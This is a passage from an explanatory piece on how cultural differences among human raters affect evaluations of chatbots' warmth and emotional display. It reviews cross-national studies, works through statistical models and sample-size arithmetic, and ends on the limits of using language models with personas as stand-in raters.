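The gap of 0.69 points is substantial, at a little more than half of the ratings' standard deviation. But the researchers grouped the countries after seeing their scores, which makes the division look neater than it would if they had chosen the groups in advance. The groups also don't separate East from West, since Japan and South Korea are in the same group as Germany and the United States. Countries culturally further from the United States tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.52), but with only ten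 countries this wasn't statistically significant.

Each of these participants had a different conversation with GPT-4o, whereas viewers of the android Nikola all saw the same clips. GPT-4o may have written more warmly in Portuguese than in German, or Brazilians may have brought up subjects that led to livelier replies. The gap could therefore come from what the chatbot wrote as well as from how people judged it.

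How human a chatbot seems is also a poor measure of its emotional display. When the researchers asked what made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their perspective, and 23% how fast it replied. Only 5.5% mentioned empathy, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. About three quarters said they would prefer a more humanlike chatbot, but many may have wanted one that followed the conversation better.

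### Changing design and warmth separately

In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied two features of the chatbot's behaviour, which they called design characteristics and conversational sociability. They recruited 400 people each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States.

| Feature | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji as its picture, steady and fast replies, neutral wording | Human emoji as its picture, a local first name, replies of varying speed and length, slang and emoji |
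| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, with friendly follow-up questions and a style adapted to the user |

Setting each of these two features high or low produced four chatbots, and about 100 people in each country talked to each one. On average, the chatbot that was high only on design scored 0.20 points higher on human-likeness than the one that was low on both features, and the chatbot that was high only on sociability scored 0.18 points higher. The chatbot that was high on both scored 0.39 points higher, almost exactly the sum of the two separate increases. It also scored higher on qualities such as warmth and empathy, but people didn't find it more competent or intelligent.

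The researchers measured trust through behaviour, using a trust game in which a player decides how many points to give a partner in the hope of getting some back. The points affected participants' real rewards. Across all six countries, people entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike chatbots. The sample was large enough to rule out anything but a small average effect.

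People wrote more to the most humanlike chatbot, but it also wrote more to them, without being instructed to. They may have written more because its messages were longer, so the increase isn't clear evidence that they enjoyed the warmth.

### Brazil and Japan

An average effect of zero can hide opposite reactions in different countries, and some of the results suggest this happened. In Brazil, more humanlike versions of the chatbot made people more willing to use it again and more likely to see it as a friend. People also reported trusting it more, and they wrote more. In Japan, one of the versions made people less willing to use the chatbot again, less likely to see it as a friend and less trusting of it by their own account.

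That version had high design and low sociability. It used slang, emoji and a human name, but its manner was factual. The drops that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report for Japan therefore don't show that Japanese users dislike warmth. They may have disliked the slang, the name or the uneven reply times, or found it odd that a chatbot with a human name showed no interest in them.

The researchers suggest that people in Japan are more used to humanlike machines and so notice more quickly when one seems inauthentic. Language may also be a reason, because Japanese speakers have to choose between plain and polite verb forms. A chatbot instructed to be informal could therefore sound rude to a stranger in Japanese when it would not in English. Japanese raters could check this by reading the conversations and marking sentences that seemed too familiar.

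The results for individual countries are also imprecise. If ratings varied about as much as in the first experiment, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin of error for the difference between two chatbots in one country would be:

1.96 × 1.2 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.33 points

Sociability alone raised human-likeness by only 0.18 points across the whole sample, so the experiment would probably find no significant effect in a single country even if people there reacted exactly like everyone else. The combined version's effect on human-likeness was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, and this difference may be partly due to chance.

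Some of these effects could also be due to chance. The researchers compared three versions with the least humanlike one, on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If the changes had made no difference anywhere, about five comparisons would still pass the usual 5% threshold on average. The Brazilian results are more persuasive than one significant effect would be because several measures rose together, though all of them came from the same 400 people.

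Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory and say they aren't meant to support definitive conclusions about any country, but their abstract makes the stronger claim that the effects depend on culture. For a firmer test, researchers would need to recruit several hundred people per version in Brazil and Japan, decide beforehand which outcome to compare, and ask participants how warm the chatbot seemed and whether that was too much. The published breakdown of perceived qualities by country covers only human-likeness, so it can't distinguish Japanese participants who noticed the warmth and didn't want it from those who never noticed it.

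### Choosing a reply for one's own culture

Researchers can also keep the message the same and ask people which style suits it. For *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) consulted four professors who study culture and chose six situations in which manners vary, such as offering food, giving criticism and talking about achievements. They combined these with eight relationships, including husband and wife, boss and employee, and neighbours, to make 48 short conversations. An OpenAI model wrote five possible replies to each, and the researchers checked them all.

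In one conversation, a man explains how failing an exam changed the way he studies. In the proud version, he calls his new routine "superior" and is sure he will pass every future exam. In the humble version, he says the failure reminded him to work harder.

The 24 annotators came from eight countries: China, India, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. They chose the reply that best fitted their own norms. The American annotators preferred more self-disclosure than any other group, especially at work and in everyday encounters. The Nigerian annotators preferred more insistence when someone offered food or gifts. The Indian annotators expected more gratitude between colleagues than within a family, where people may see help as a duty.

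The Indian result shows that a developer would need to know whether Indian users see a chatbot as more like a colleague or a relative, as well as whether they like effusive thanks in general. The annotators' choices don't show how users see chatbots, because none of the eight relationships was between a person and a chatbot.

There were only three annotators per country, and all the conversations were in English. Havaldar and colleagues made some allowance for disagreement by accepting a range of replies, which they calculated from the average choice and the standard deviation:

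accepted range = average ± 0.674 × standard deviation

If choices followed a bell curve, this range would contain the middle half of them. Suppose the replies run from 1 (proudest) to 5 (humblest), and three annotators choose 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the range runs from about 1.3 to 2.7. Its ends round to 1 and 3, so replies 1, 2 and 3 all count as acceptable. If all three annotators had chosen reply 2, only that reply would count.

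In the benchmark's main result, five language models, since overtaken by newer ones, picked an acceptable reply an average of 64% of the time for the United States and for the Netherlands, but only 49% for India. A random guess would be right 60% of the time when three replies are acceptable and 20% when only one is. The difference between countries could therefore partly reflect how much each trio of annotators disagreed, as well as how well the models knew local manners.

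### Emoji in conversations about mental health

Emoji are a simple way to make text look warmer. For *AI chatbots in mental Health* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 394 people in the United States and 401 in China read conversations between ChatGPT and someone seeking help with anxiety or depression. ChatGPT's replies either contained emoji or were plain text, the person seeking help either shared painful feelings or asked practical questions, and the conversation had either one exchange or several (Petrova, 2026, *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*).

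American readers rated the quality of the information lower when it came with emoji. Emoji also made them less willing to use the service themselves when the person in the conversation had shared painful feelings. A smiley may look careless in advice about depression, even if it makes a recipe friendlier. Longer conversations raised the Americans' ratings of both the information and the emotional support.

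None of these changes made a clear difference to the Chinese ratings, which were the highest in the study. Many of these ratings were already at the top of the scale, so we can't conclude that Chinese users don't mind emoji. A participant who gives the highest mark to both the plain version and the one with emoji may still prefer one of them. Lee and colleagues could have tested for this by showing participants the two versions side by side and asking them to choose.

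The Chinese participants also read translations of the English replies used in the American part of the study. ChatGPT's own Chinese replies were longer and more detailed, so the researchers used translations to keep the two sets comparable, and three bilingual reviewers checked the translations. That was the right choice for comparing readers, but it means the Chinese participants rated something different from what ChatGPT would have written for them.

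The participants were also reading about someone else's troubles. A frightened person may welcome a heart that an observer finds silly, or may find it more insulting than the observer does.

### Reactions to the display or to chatbots in general

People may rate a warm reply highly because they like its warmth or because they like chatbots. Attitudes to chatbots vary between countries even before people read any replies. In a 2025 study by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, East Asian participants were more open than Western ones to chatbots as social companions. According to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, greater exposure to such chatbots did not fully explain the difference. The participants responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the study can't show which style of reply they would like.

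This general openness also contrasts with the Japanese reaction to GPT-4o's humanlike design. Someone can like the idea of a chatbot companion and still dislike how a particular one writes, so a survey of attitudes is an unreliable guide to how people will respond to a specific display.

Attitudes can differ greatly between neighbouring countries too. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries in November 2025. In the United Kingdom, 59% had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Among these users, the British and Americans reported the most trust and benefits, and the Dutch the least. A British panel might therefore rate almost any sympathetic chatbot higher than a Dutch panel would.

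Some of that difference comes from who answered. The British and American participants were younger and reported higher social status than the others. People with high status tended to view chatbots more favourably, and those over 45 less favourably. After allowing for such characteristics, Amat-Lefort and colleagues attributed only about 4% to 6% of the remaining variation to country. They conclude that demographics matter more than culture, but the low figure doesn't establish that, because most of the variation could come from personal differences the survey didn't measure. It does suggest that knowing someone's nationality helps little in predicting how that person views a chatbot's support.

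General attitudes, like a rater's leniency, largely cancel out when an evaluator compares two versions within each country. Suppose British raters give a plain reply 3.8 and a warm one 4.2, while Dutch raters give them 3.0 and 3.4. The British scores are higher, but warmth adds 0.4 points in both countries, so the developer has no reason to write a cooler version for the Netherlands. The American ratings of emoji are evidence about the emotional display because the Americans who read plain text had the same general background as those who saw emoji. Everyone in the ten-country experiment talked to the same kind of chatbot, so the gap between 3.98 and 3.29 isn't evidence about the display.

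Subtracting one score from the other won't help if attitudes change how people respond to warmth. Someone who would never discuss a personal problem with a machine may find a sympathetic reply creepy, while someone who does so every week may find a plain one cold. An evaluator could ask people whether they confide in chatbots before showing them any replies, then compare people with similar habits across countries. If Dutch and British people who already confide in chatbots want the same reply, the developer may learn more by asking users how they use the chatbot than where they live.

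## When does a mismatched panel change the result of an evaluation?

A mismatched panel picks a different winner only when the two groups of raters disagree about how the systems compare by more than the winner's lead. An evaluator therefore needs to separate this disagreement from everything else that makes the two panels' scores differ.

### The parts of a rating

The simple sum of a system's quality, a rater's leniency and random error has no place for culture, so statisticians add more terms:

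rating = overall average + system + culture + system-by-culture interaction + rater + item + error

The system effect is how far a system scores above or below average across all the pools. The culture effect is how much higher or lower one pool rates every system. The system-by-culture interaction is how much higher or lower one pool rates a particular system, beyond those two effects. Some items (the sentences or clips that people judge) also score higher than others, whichever system produces them.

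In a similar sum, Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, separates the terms that change the order of scores from those that move all the scores together. A culture effect moves them together. Suppose pool 1 gives two systems 4.0 and 3.6, and pool 2 gives them 3.5 and 3.1. The ranking stays the same, but if the company requires at least 3.5, the weaker system passes in pool 1 and fails in pool 2. Similarly, Japanese-accented speech passed with Japanese raters and failed with English ones.

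Pass marks are unreliable even when the raters' culture stays the same. Cooper and colleagues warn that opinion scores from separate listening tests are not comparable, so a company that takes its pass mark of 3.5 from someone else's paper has little reason to trust it in any country.

### When the ranking reverses

An interaction can do more damage. In this invented example, the pools prefer different systems.

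| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Pool 2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | −0.2 |

The interaction is the difference between the two leads: 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6. (The two-by-two calculation for the in-group advantage uses the same subtraction and then halves the result.)

The overall winner depends on how many users resemble each pool. If *w* is the share who resemble pool 1, then:

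A's overall lead = 0.4*w* − 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.6*w* − 0.2

A wins only if *w* is more than one third. With equal weights, A leads by 0.10, but if 30% of users resemble pool 1, B leads by 0.02. A company that recruits half its raters from each pool could therefore choose A when B would suit its actual users slightly better.

A lead of 0.02 is a poor reason to give everyone B, though, since users like those in pool 1 would rate it 0.4 points lower than A. If the company can offer both systems, it can give each group the one it prefers. With 30% of users in pool 1, the average rating would be 3.65, compared with 3.53 if everyone got B.

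Something similar happened in a test of computer-generated music. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (Spanio, Zampini and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of MusicGen, a program that turns written prompts into music. One version had extra training to make its music suggest sweet, sour, bitter or salty tastes. In the test, 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan listened to pairs of clips, one from each version, and marked their preference on a slider from 0 to 10.

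The version with extra training came out ahead by 0.43 points in Argentina and 0.47 in Italy. In Japan the estimate was −0.15, too close to zero to show a preference either way. The difference between the countries was statistically significant. A team that tested only in Italy, where the researchers had run their original study, would have concluded that the extra training helped, while one that tested only in Japan would have found no benefit.

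Culture may not fully explain the result. The Japanese participants were on average 15 years younger than the Argentine ones, and the comparison of preferences didn't adjust for age. The clips were also meant to suggest tastes, so the experiment shows that a lead can disappear in another country, but it doesn't show how often this happens with emotional displays.

### How many raters and items

To test for an interaction, an evaluator can have each person rate both systems, subtract one score from the other, and compare the average difference in the two pools. The number of raters needed in each pool is approximately:

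*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / interaction²

SD is the standard deviation of the raters' differences, which measures how much raters in the same pool vary in how strongly they prefer A. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that four out of five such studies would detect an interaction of the stated size. The table assumes an SD of 1.

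| Size of the interaction | Raters needed in each pool |
|---|---|
| 1.25 points | About 10 |
| 0.6 points | About 44 |
| 0.3 points | About 175 |

Many panels in this field have about ten people per country, so they can reliably detect only interactions of about 1.25 points or more, which is very large on a five-point scale. If such a study finds no significant difference between countries, the evaluator has learned very little. Cooper and colleagues similarly warn against treating two systems as equivalent just because a test found no significant difference between them.

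With 44 raters per pool, an evaluator could usually show that the pools disagree, but may not be able to tell which system pool 2 prefers. Detecting B's lead of 0.2 in pool 2 with the same power would take nearly 200 raters from that pool. With 44 per pool, the evaluator could easily find a significant lead for A in pool 1 and no significant lead in pool 2. As with the android Nikola's expressions, a significant result in only one country is not a test of the difference between countries.

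An evaluation needs even more raters when each person can judge only one system, as in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiments, where each participant talked to one version of a chatbot. Differences in how leniently people rate then no longer cancel out. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes about 126 people for each system in each pool, or roughly 500 in total, instead of 88.

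Evaluators must sample items as well as people, because two pools of raters may agree about how a voice says "I'm sorry for your loss" but disagree about how it says "Great news!" Suppose the interaction varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.6. With four sentences, the choice of sentences alone gives the average interaction a standard error of 0.6/√4 = 0.3, and adding raters won't reduce it. With 36 sentences, this error falls to 0.1.

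The music experiment shows that the choice of items can change the result. The advantage in Argentina and Italy came from the sweet and sour prompts, and so did most of the difference between countries. The salty prompts showed no advantage in any of the three countries, so if Spanio and colleagues had used only those, they would have concluded that the extra training had failed.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example from 40 participants and 40 items. Their advice is for reaction-time studies, where effects are often small compared with the noise, so a rating study may need fewer. But researchers often recruit more people to judge the same few clips, and the advice is a useful reminder that the number of clips matters too.

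The number of rater pools also limits what an evaluator can claim. A company that sells only in the United States and Japan needs results from only those two countries. A researcher who says that a voice works "across cultures" treats the pools as a sample of all cultures, and two or three pools are a tiny sample. Kishore uses simulated ratings from three language models to illustrate the problem. The estimated variance in how severely the models rate was 0.077, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 4.1.

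### Response styles

The rating model assumes that people differ only in how leniently they use the scale. But they also differ in how readily they agree with statements and how willing they are to use the ends of a scale. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises Harzing's survey of these habits in 26 countries. People in southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more readily than those in northern and western Europe. Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the middle of the scale most often.

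Response styles depend on the subject of the questions as well as the country, so an evaluator can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount for each country. In *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009) measured people's tendency to agree in 16 countries, on an index from −1 to 1. The average was 0.20 for questions about social inequality and 0.07 for questions about the role of government. According to *Clusters of cultures*, older and less educated people also tend to agree more readily, so a student panel in one country and a general panel in another may differ just because of their age and education.

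Participants in the music experiment also rated clips from 1 to 5 on 12 descriptions, such as "sweet", "happy" and "sad". The Japanese average was 2.69, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy, which is the opposite of what Harzing's survey would suggest. But Japanese participants gave a 1 or a 5 only 26% of the time, while the other two groups did so almost half the time. Most of the descriptions probably didn't fit a given clip, so someone who avoids the ends of a scale would give a 2 instead of a 1. The same person would give a 4 instead of a 5 to a voice that everyone liked. Avoiding the ends can therefore raise a country's average in one test and lower it in another.

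A habit of answering closer to the middle of the scale can also look like a system-by-culture interaction. Suppose pool 1 gives system A an average of 4.6 and system B an average of 3.4. People in pool 2 have the same opinions but move every answer halfway towards 3, so their averages are 3.8 and 3.2. A's lead shrinks from 1.2 to 0.6, and the evaluator finds an interaction of 0.6 that comes entirely from how the two pools use the scale.

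A reversed ranking is harder to explain this way, but it can happen when raters disagree sharply about one system. For example, suppose half of pool 1 gives A a five and half gives it a two, for an average of 3.5. B gets 60% threes and 40% fours, for an average of 3.4. If people in pool 2 feel the same but give a four wherever pool 1 would give a five, A falls to 3.0 and B stays at 3.4. Asking each person which system they prefer would give the same result in both pools.

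This ambiguity has come up in ratings of empathy. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026), Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues translated a ten-item questionnaire (PETS) into Chinese. They compared 200 people in mainland China with 200 who had answered in English, most of them living in Europe. Each person watched one of four videos and rated the system in it from 0 to 100. Two videos showed companions that responded to the user's feelings, and two showed plain apps.

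The two samples did not differ significantly in their ratings of the companions. But the Chinese participants rated the plain apps much higher than the English-language participants did, with medians up to 52 points apart on the items about emotional responsiveness. A developer would find that the companions had a large lead over the apps in the English-language sample and a much smaller lead in the Chinese sample.

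Schmidmaier and colleagues offer three explanations. Chinese participants may avoid very low ratings, as an earlier comparison with British respondents found. The samples also came from different recruitment companies. Finally, the two groups may interpret a system that shows no empathy differently. The study can't separate these explanations, so the 52 points are best read as an upper limit on the cultural difference.

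### Measurement invariance

Researchers can check part of this problem by asking several questions about the same quality. They test for measurement invariance, the condition that a scale measures the same thing in the same units in each group. For a scale of perceived warmth, they describe the answer to each question as:

answer = intercept + loading × perceived warmth + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when perceived warmth rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer people give at a fixed reference level of perceived warmth. Researchers test three levels of invariance, and each adds a requirement to the level above it in the table.

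| Level | What must be the same in both pools | What an evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | No scores yet |
| Metric | The loadings | One system's lead over another |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores, or scores against a shared pass mark |

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that with metric invariance, a one-unit increase means the same in each group. This is enough to compare A's lead in two pools, because subtracting B's score from A's removes the intercepts. Without metric invariance, the break-even point in the invented example could be wrong. If one point in pool 2 expressed as strong a feeling as two points in pool 1, B's lead of 0.2 in pool 2 would count as 0.4, and A would need more than half of the users instead of a third.

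To run the test, researchers fit a statistical model to both groups, force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal, and check how much worse the model fits. Under a common rule, a fit index called CFI may fall by no more than 0.01 at each step. For PETS it fell by 0.003 and then 0.007, so the Chinese version passed. Scales often fail when the intercepts are made equal. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, scales for Turkish- and English-speaking samples passed with equal loadings, but CFI fell by 0.023 to 0.061 with equal intercepts. The researchers could compare relationships between the scales across the two groups, but had to be cautious about comparing the groups' averages.

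Passing the test doesn't settle what caused the 52-point gap in the PETS ratings. The test looks for items that behave differently from the others. If a habit of answering raises the scores on all ten items together, the statistical model counts the increase as more perceived empathy. All ten PETS items are positive statements, such as "The system showed interest in me", so someone who is reluctant to disagree would score all of them higher. Adding some negative statements, such as "The system ignored my feelings", would help reveal this habit.

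A typical listening test can't check invariance, because listeners answer only one question about each quality. An evaluator who wants to compare average scores between countries should ask several.

### Correcting for scale use

One remedy is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting their average and dividing by how much their ratings vary. When Spanio and colleagues did this, the overall difference between countries vanished, but the countries still differed just as much in which descriptions they matched with which clips. The researchers conclude that the overall difference came mostly from how people used the rating scale. But standardising gives every person the same average, so it would have removed that difference whatever its cause. The differences in matching are more informative because standardising doesn't guarantee that they will either remain or disappear.

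Standardising also needs many varied ratings from each person. With only two ratings, it keeps which system the person scored higher and discards how much higher. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, prefer to prevent differences in scale use when collecting the data. They compared two surveys of students in 16 countries, one with five-point scales and a later one with seven-point scales. The share of middle answers fell from 21% to 13%, and countries differed less in how often people chose the middle or the ends. Differences between countries in how readily people agreed shrank much less. The two surveys also had different students and questions, so the longer scale may not explain the whole improvement.

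Ranking the options avoids these habits, as does an A/B comparison. An evaluator who also needs scores can check them against a ranking.

Anchoring vignettes are a more ambitious remedy. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people how much say they had in government, then asked the same question about several imaginary people in short descriptions. One person's neighbours are about to vote out a politician over a lack of clean water, while another can't vote and "suffers in silence". Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how people rate them show differences in how they use the scale. People in China reported having more say than people in Mexico, but *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* explains that correcting for these differences reversed the order, because the Chinese respondents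 had lower standards for what counted as having a say.

An evaluator could adapt this to a chatbot's warmth by describing three bank clerks, one curt, one polite and one affectionate.

| | Curt clerk | Polite clerk | Affectionate clerk | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater in Ohio | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater in Osaka | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The two people's raw scores for the chatbot differ by a point, but each gives it the same score as the polite clerk. The evaluator can compare how each person rates the chatbot relative to the clerk instead of comparing the raw scores.

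The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the descriptions as for the thing they are really rating, and that they all understand each description in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions with older adults in eight African and Asian countries and found that neither held between countries. Text vignettes also make surveys longer and more tiring, which is one reason Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures instead in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*.

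The second assumption is especially risky for emotional displays. If the rater in Osaka finds the polite clerk's manner colder than the rater in Ohio does, the correction will hide a real cultural difference. Using recorded voices as reference points would make this worse, because the two raters may hear those voices differently too. Descriptions of actions, such as staying late to help a customer, are safer than examples of tone.

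Translation needs its own checks. The PETS team commissioned independent translations into Chinese and back into English, and asked bilingual experts to settle the wording. They rejected one common translation of "sympathized" because it often implies pity. They also brought in four more researchers when the panel's wording for "emotionally intelligent" changed meaning when translated back into English.

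Back-translation can still miss differences in how strong the labels are. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which people judged how positive the labels on a rating scale were. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" 87, while the equivalent Japanese labels scored 91 and 101. A Japanese rater who chooses the word for "good" may therefore be giving higher praise than an American who chooses "very good". Labelling only the ends of the scale reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the end labels also need translating.

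No single correction for differences in scale use is reliably best. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a 45-country study that had found that reported experiences of love rose with economic development and then fell. Once they allowed for differences between countries in the use of extreme answers, the evidence no longer supported that pattern. They advise researchers to try several plausible corrections and see whether the conclusion survives. If A wins in pool 1 and B wins in pool 2 on raw scores, standardised scores and a direct preference question, scale use is unlikely to explain the reversal.

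### Differences within a country

Two people in the same country can disagree more than the averages of two countries do. In the invented example, A's average lead differs by 0.6 between the pools, while individual leads within each pool have a standard deviation of 1. If individual leads follow a bell curve, about 66% of pool 1 and 42% of pool 2 prefer A. With equal numbers in each pool, pool membership explains only about 8% of the variation in how much people prefer A, but the difference between the pools is still enough to reverse the winner.

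On the same figures, about 54% of people get the system they prefer if everyone gets A, and about 62% do if each country's pool gets its own favourite. More than a third would still get the system they like less, which strengthens the case for letting users adjust a display themselves. Some of the individual variation is noise, however, and an evaluator can find out how much by asking some raters to judge the same displays again a week later.

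Researchers have found that people's preferences for chatbot replies vary widely within countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), people in five countries chose between replies that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and substantial numbers in every country favoured each combination of values.

Age can matter more than politics or ethnicity in the makeup of a panel. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom talk to pairs of chatbots, drawn from a set of 28, and choose the better one. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth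 among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to panels sorted by such characteristics, so the company benefits if those characteristics matter. People also judged the chatbots as a whole, not their emotional displays. Still, the results are a good reason to match national panels by age. If an American panel is mostly students and a Japanese panel is mostly retired people, an evaluator could easily mistake an age difference for a cultural one.

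### A pilot with two pools

Before paying for matched panels in every country, an evaluator can run a pilot to test whether the choice of panel matters for a particular product.

1. Name the users. "Customers of a Japanese bank, mostly over 50, who phone about their accounts" is more useful than "Japanese users". The evaluator should also estimate what share of all users each group represents.

2. Choose the matching variable, which is the characteristic most likely to make people disagree about this display. For a gesture it may be where they grew up, and for a voice it may be their native language. For a sympathetic reply it may be whether they already confide in chatbots. Studies of exposure to other cultures suggest asking where people have lived as well. The pools should be alike in other respects, especially age.

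3. Cross the systems with the pools, so that people in both pools rate both systems on the same varied set of items, in random order and with checked translations. Working conditions should match too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, in which case adding more raters under those conditions wouldn't cancel the bias. They have not yet tested this idea, but similar workloads and breaks are a cheap precaution.

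4. Test the interaction. Before collecting any data, the evaluator should decide how large an interaction would change the decision. If A leads by 0.4 in the usual pool, an interaction above 0.4 would reverse the ranking in the other. With 44 raters per pool and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 0.42 points either way. An estimate of −0.1 would then make a reversal unlikely, while an estimate of 0.3 would call for more raters.

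5. Report the results by pool: the number of raters, each system's average, the lead, and the interaction with its margin of error. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that rankings from pooled preferences may reflect the values of the most active groups. If the evaluator also gives an overall score, the weights should come from the users, not from how many people happened to sign up in each country.

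At $10 per person, the rate in Chiang and colleagues' study, 88 raters would cost $880 before platform fees and translation. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 would take 350 raters and cost $3,500. If one system leads by a wide margin, a company may not need that precision, since a small interaction couldn't change its choice.

Some raters are hard to recruit whatever the budget. Schmidmaier and colleagues had to use a second recruitment company because Prolific had too few participants in mainland China. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset about values, found too few Prolific participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. In the countries where recruitment was possible, it asked people which of two replies was more typical of values commonly held in their country, instead of which they agreed with. A small panel can answer the same kind of question about a display, such as whether most customers would find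 a voice too cheerful for a bank. The answers may reflect stereotypes, so they are better for spotting possible problems than for choosing a winner.

Publishing the results by pool also keeps them useful when the mix of users changes. If the share of users who resemble pool 1 falls from 60% to 30%, the company can recalculate A's overall lead without running the test again.

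## Can a language model stand in for raters from another culture?

An evaluator who can't recruit 44 raters in Japan could instead ask a large language model (LLM) to answer as a Japanese person. Researchers call a model that replaces human raters an "LLM judge" and the description of the person it should imitate a "persona". For example, the evaluator might write "You are a 60-year-old woman from Osaka who phones her bank", show the judge a chatbot's reply, and ask it to rate the reply's warmth from 1 to 5. Hundreds of answers would cost very little and arrive within minutes.

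A language model's answers would need to have the same average as those of a panel in Osaka to replace it, or the evaluator couldn't compare them with a pass mark. They would also need the same spread, because an average doesn't show how much raters disagree. Most importantly, they would need to differ from American answers as real Japanese answers do, because that difference determines whether the two countries prefer different systems.

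### Six models take an emotion survey

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with the questions that Salvador's team had asked European Americans, Mexicans and Chileans about expressing their emotions. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. In each prompt, they gave the model one of three personas, such as a white American born and living in the United States, described a situation, and asked how strongly that person would express one emotion, from 1 to 6. They ran each prompt 190 times to roughly match the number of people in each national group.

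The models reproduced some broad patterns, such as stronger expression of pleasant emotions than unpleasant ones. But for both cultural groups, all six models expressed socially engaging emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than self-asserting ones, such as pride and anger. This matched the Latin American data but contradicted the European American data. The researchers suggest that training chatbots to be agreeable may have contributed. A model with this tendency, used as a rater, could overestimate how much closeness American users want from a chatbot, although the survey asked only how people express their own emotions.

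The models' answers also varied too little. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this by calculating how many points of the scale each group effectively used:

effective number of points = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers at each point. The result is 1 if every answer is the same and 6 if the answers are spread evenly over all six points.

| Group | People | Average of the six models |
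|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Mexico | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Chile | 5.3 | 3.2 |

Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the prompt described the same person 190 times, while real Americans differ in age, family and temperament. But an evaluator who uses a persona this way could easily take the small margin of error from repeated answers as a sign that the estimate is accurate. Suppose people in Osaka would give a voice 3.4 on average, and the judge's answers average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 190 answers, the margin of error is only 0.07 points, but the estimate is still 0.6 too high.

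Asking several models isn't the same as asking several people, because the models' ratings agreed more with each other (an average correlation of 0.72) than with people's (0.47). Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hardly made most models' answers more varied. Qwen's answers did become more varied, but they moved further from the human patterns.

### Prompt language and answer format

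The researchers had written the Mexican and Chilean prompts in Spanish, as in the human survey. They scored each model on eight patterns from the survey, adding a point for each one it reproduced and subtracting one for each it reversed. When they switched the prompts to English, all six models improved, and the average score rose from 2.3 to 4.7. The switch couldn't correct the error about European Americans, whose prompts were already in English. Still, prompting a judge in the users' language may not bring its answers closer to theirs.

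Changing the question improved some models' answers and made others worse. In the survey, Latin Americans expressed emotions more strongly overall than European Americans did. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked the models directly which of the two would be more expressive, GPT-4o mini, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi usually chose the Latin American, though their separate ratings had not shown this difference. Mistral and Qwen, whose separate ratings had shown it, now usually chose the European American. Qwen did so about 98% of the time.

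The forced choice also did not remove the main error, since only Gemini favoured self-asserting over engaging emotions for the European American persona. A format that improves one model's answers can therefore make another's worse, so an evaluator would need human data to know which format to trust.

### Events from 15 countries

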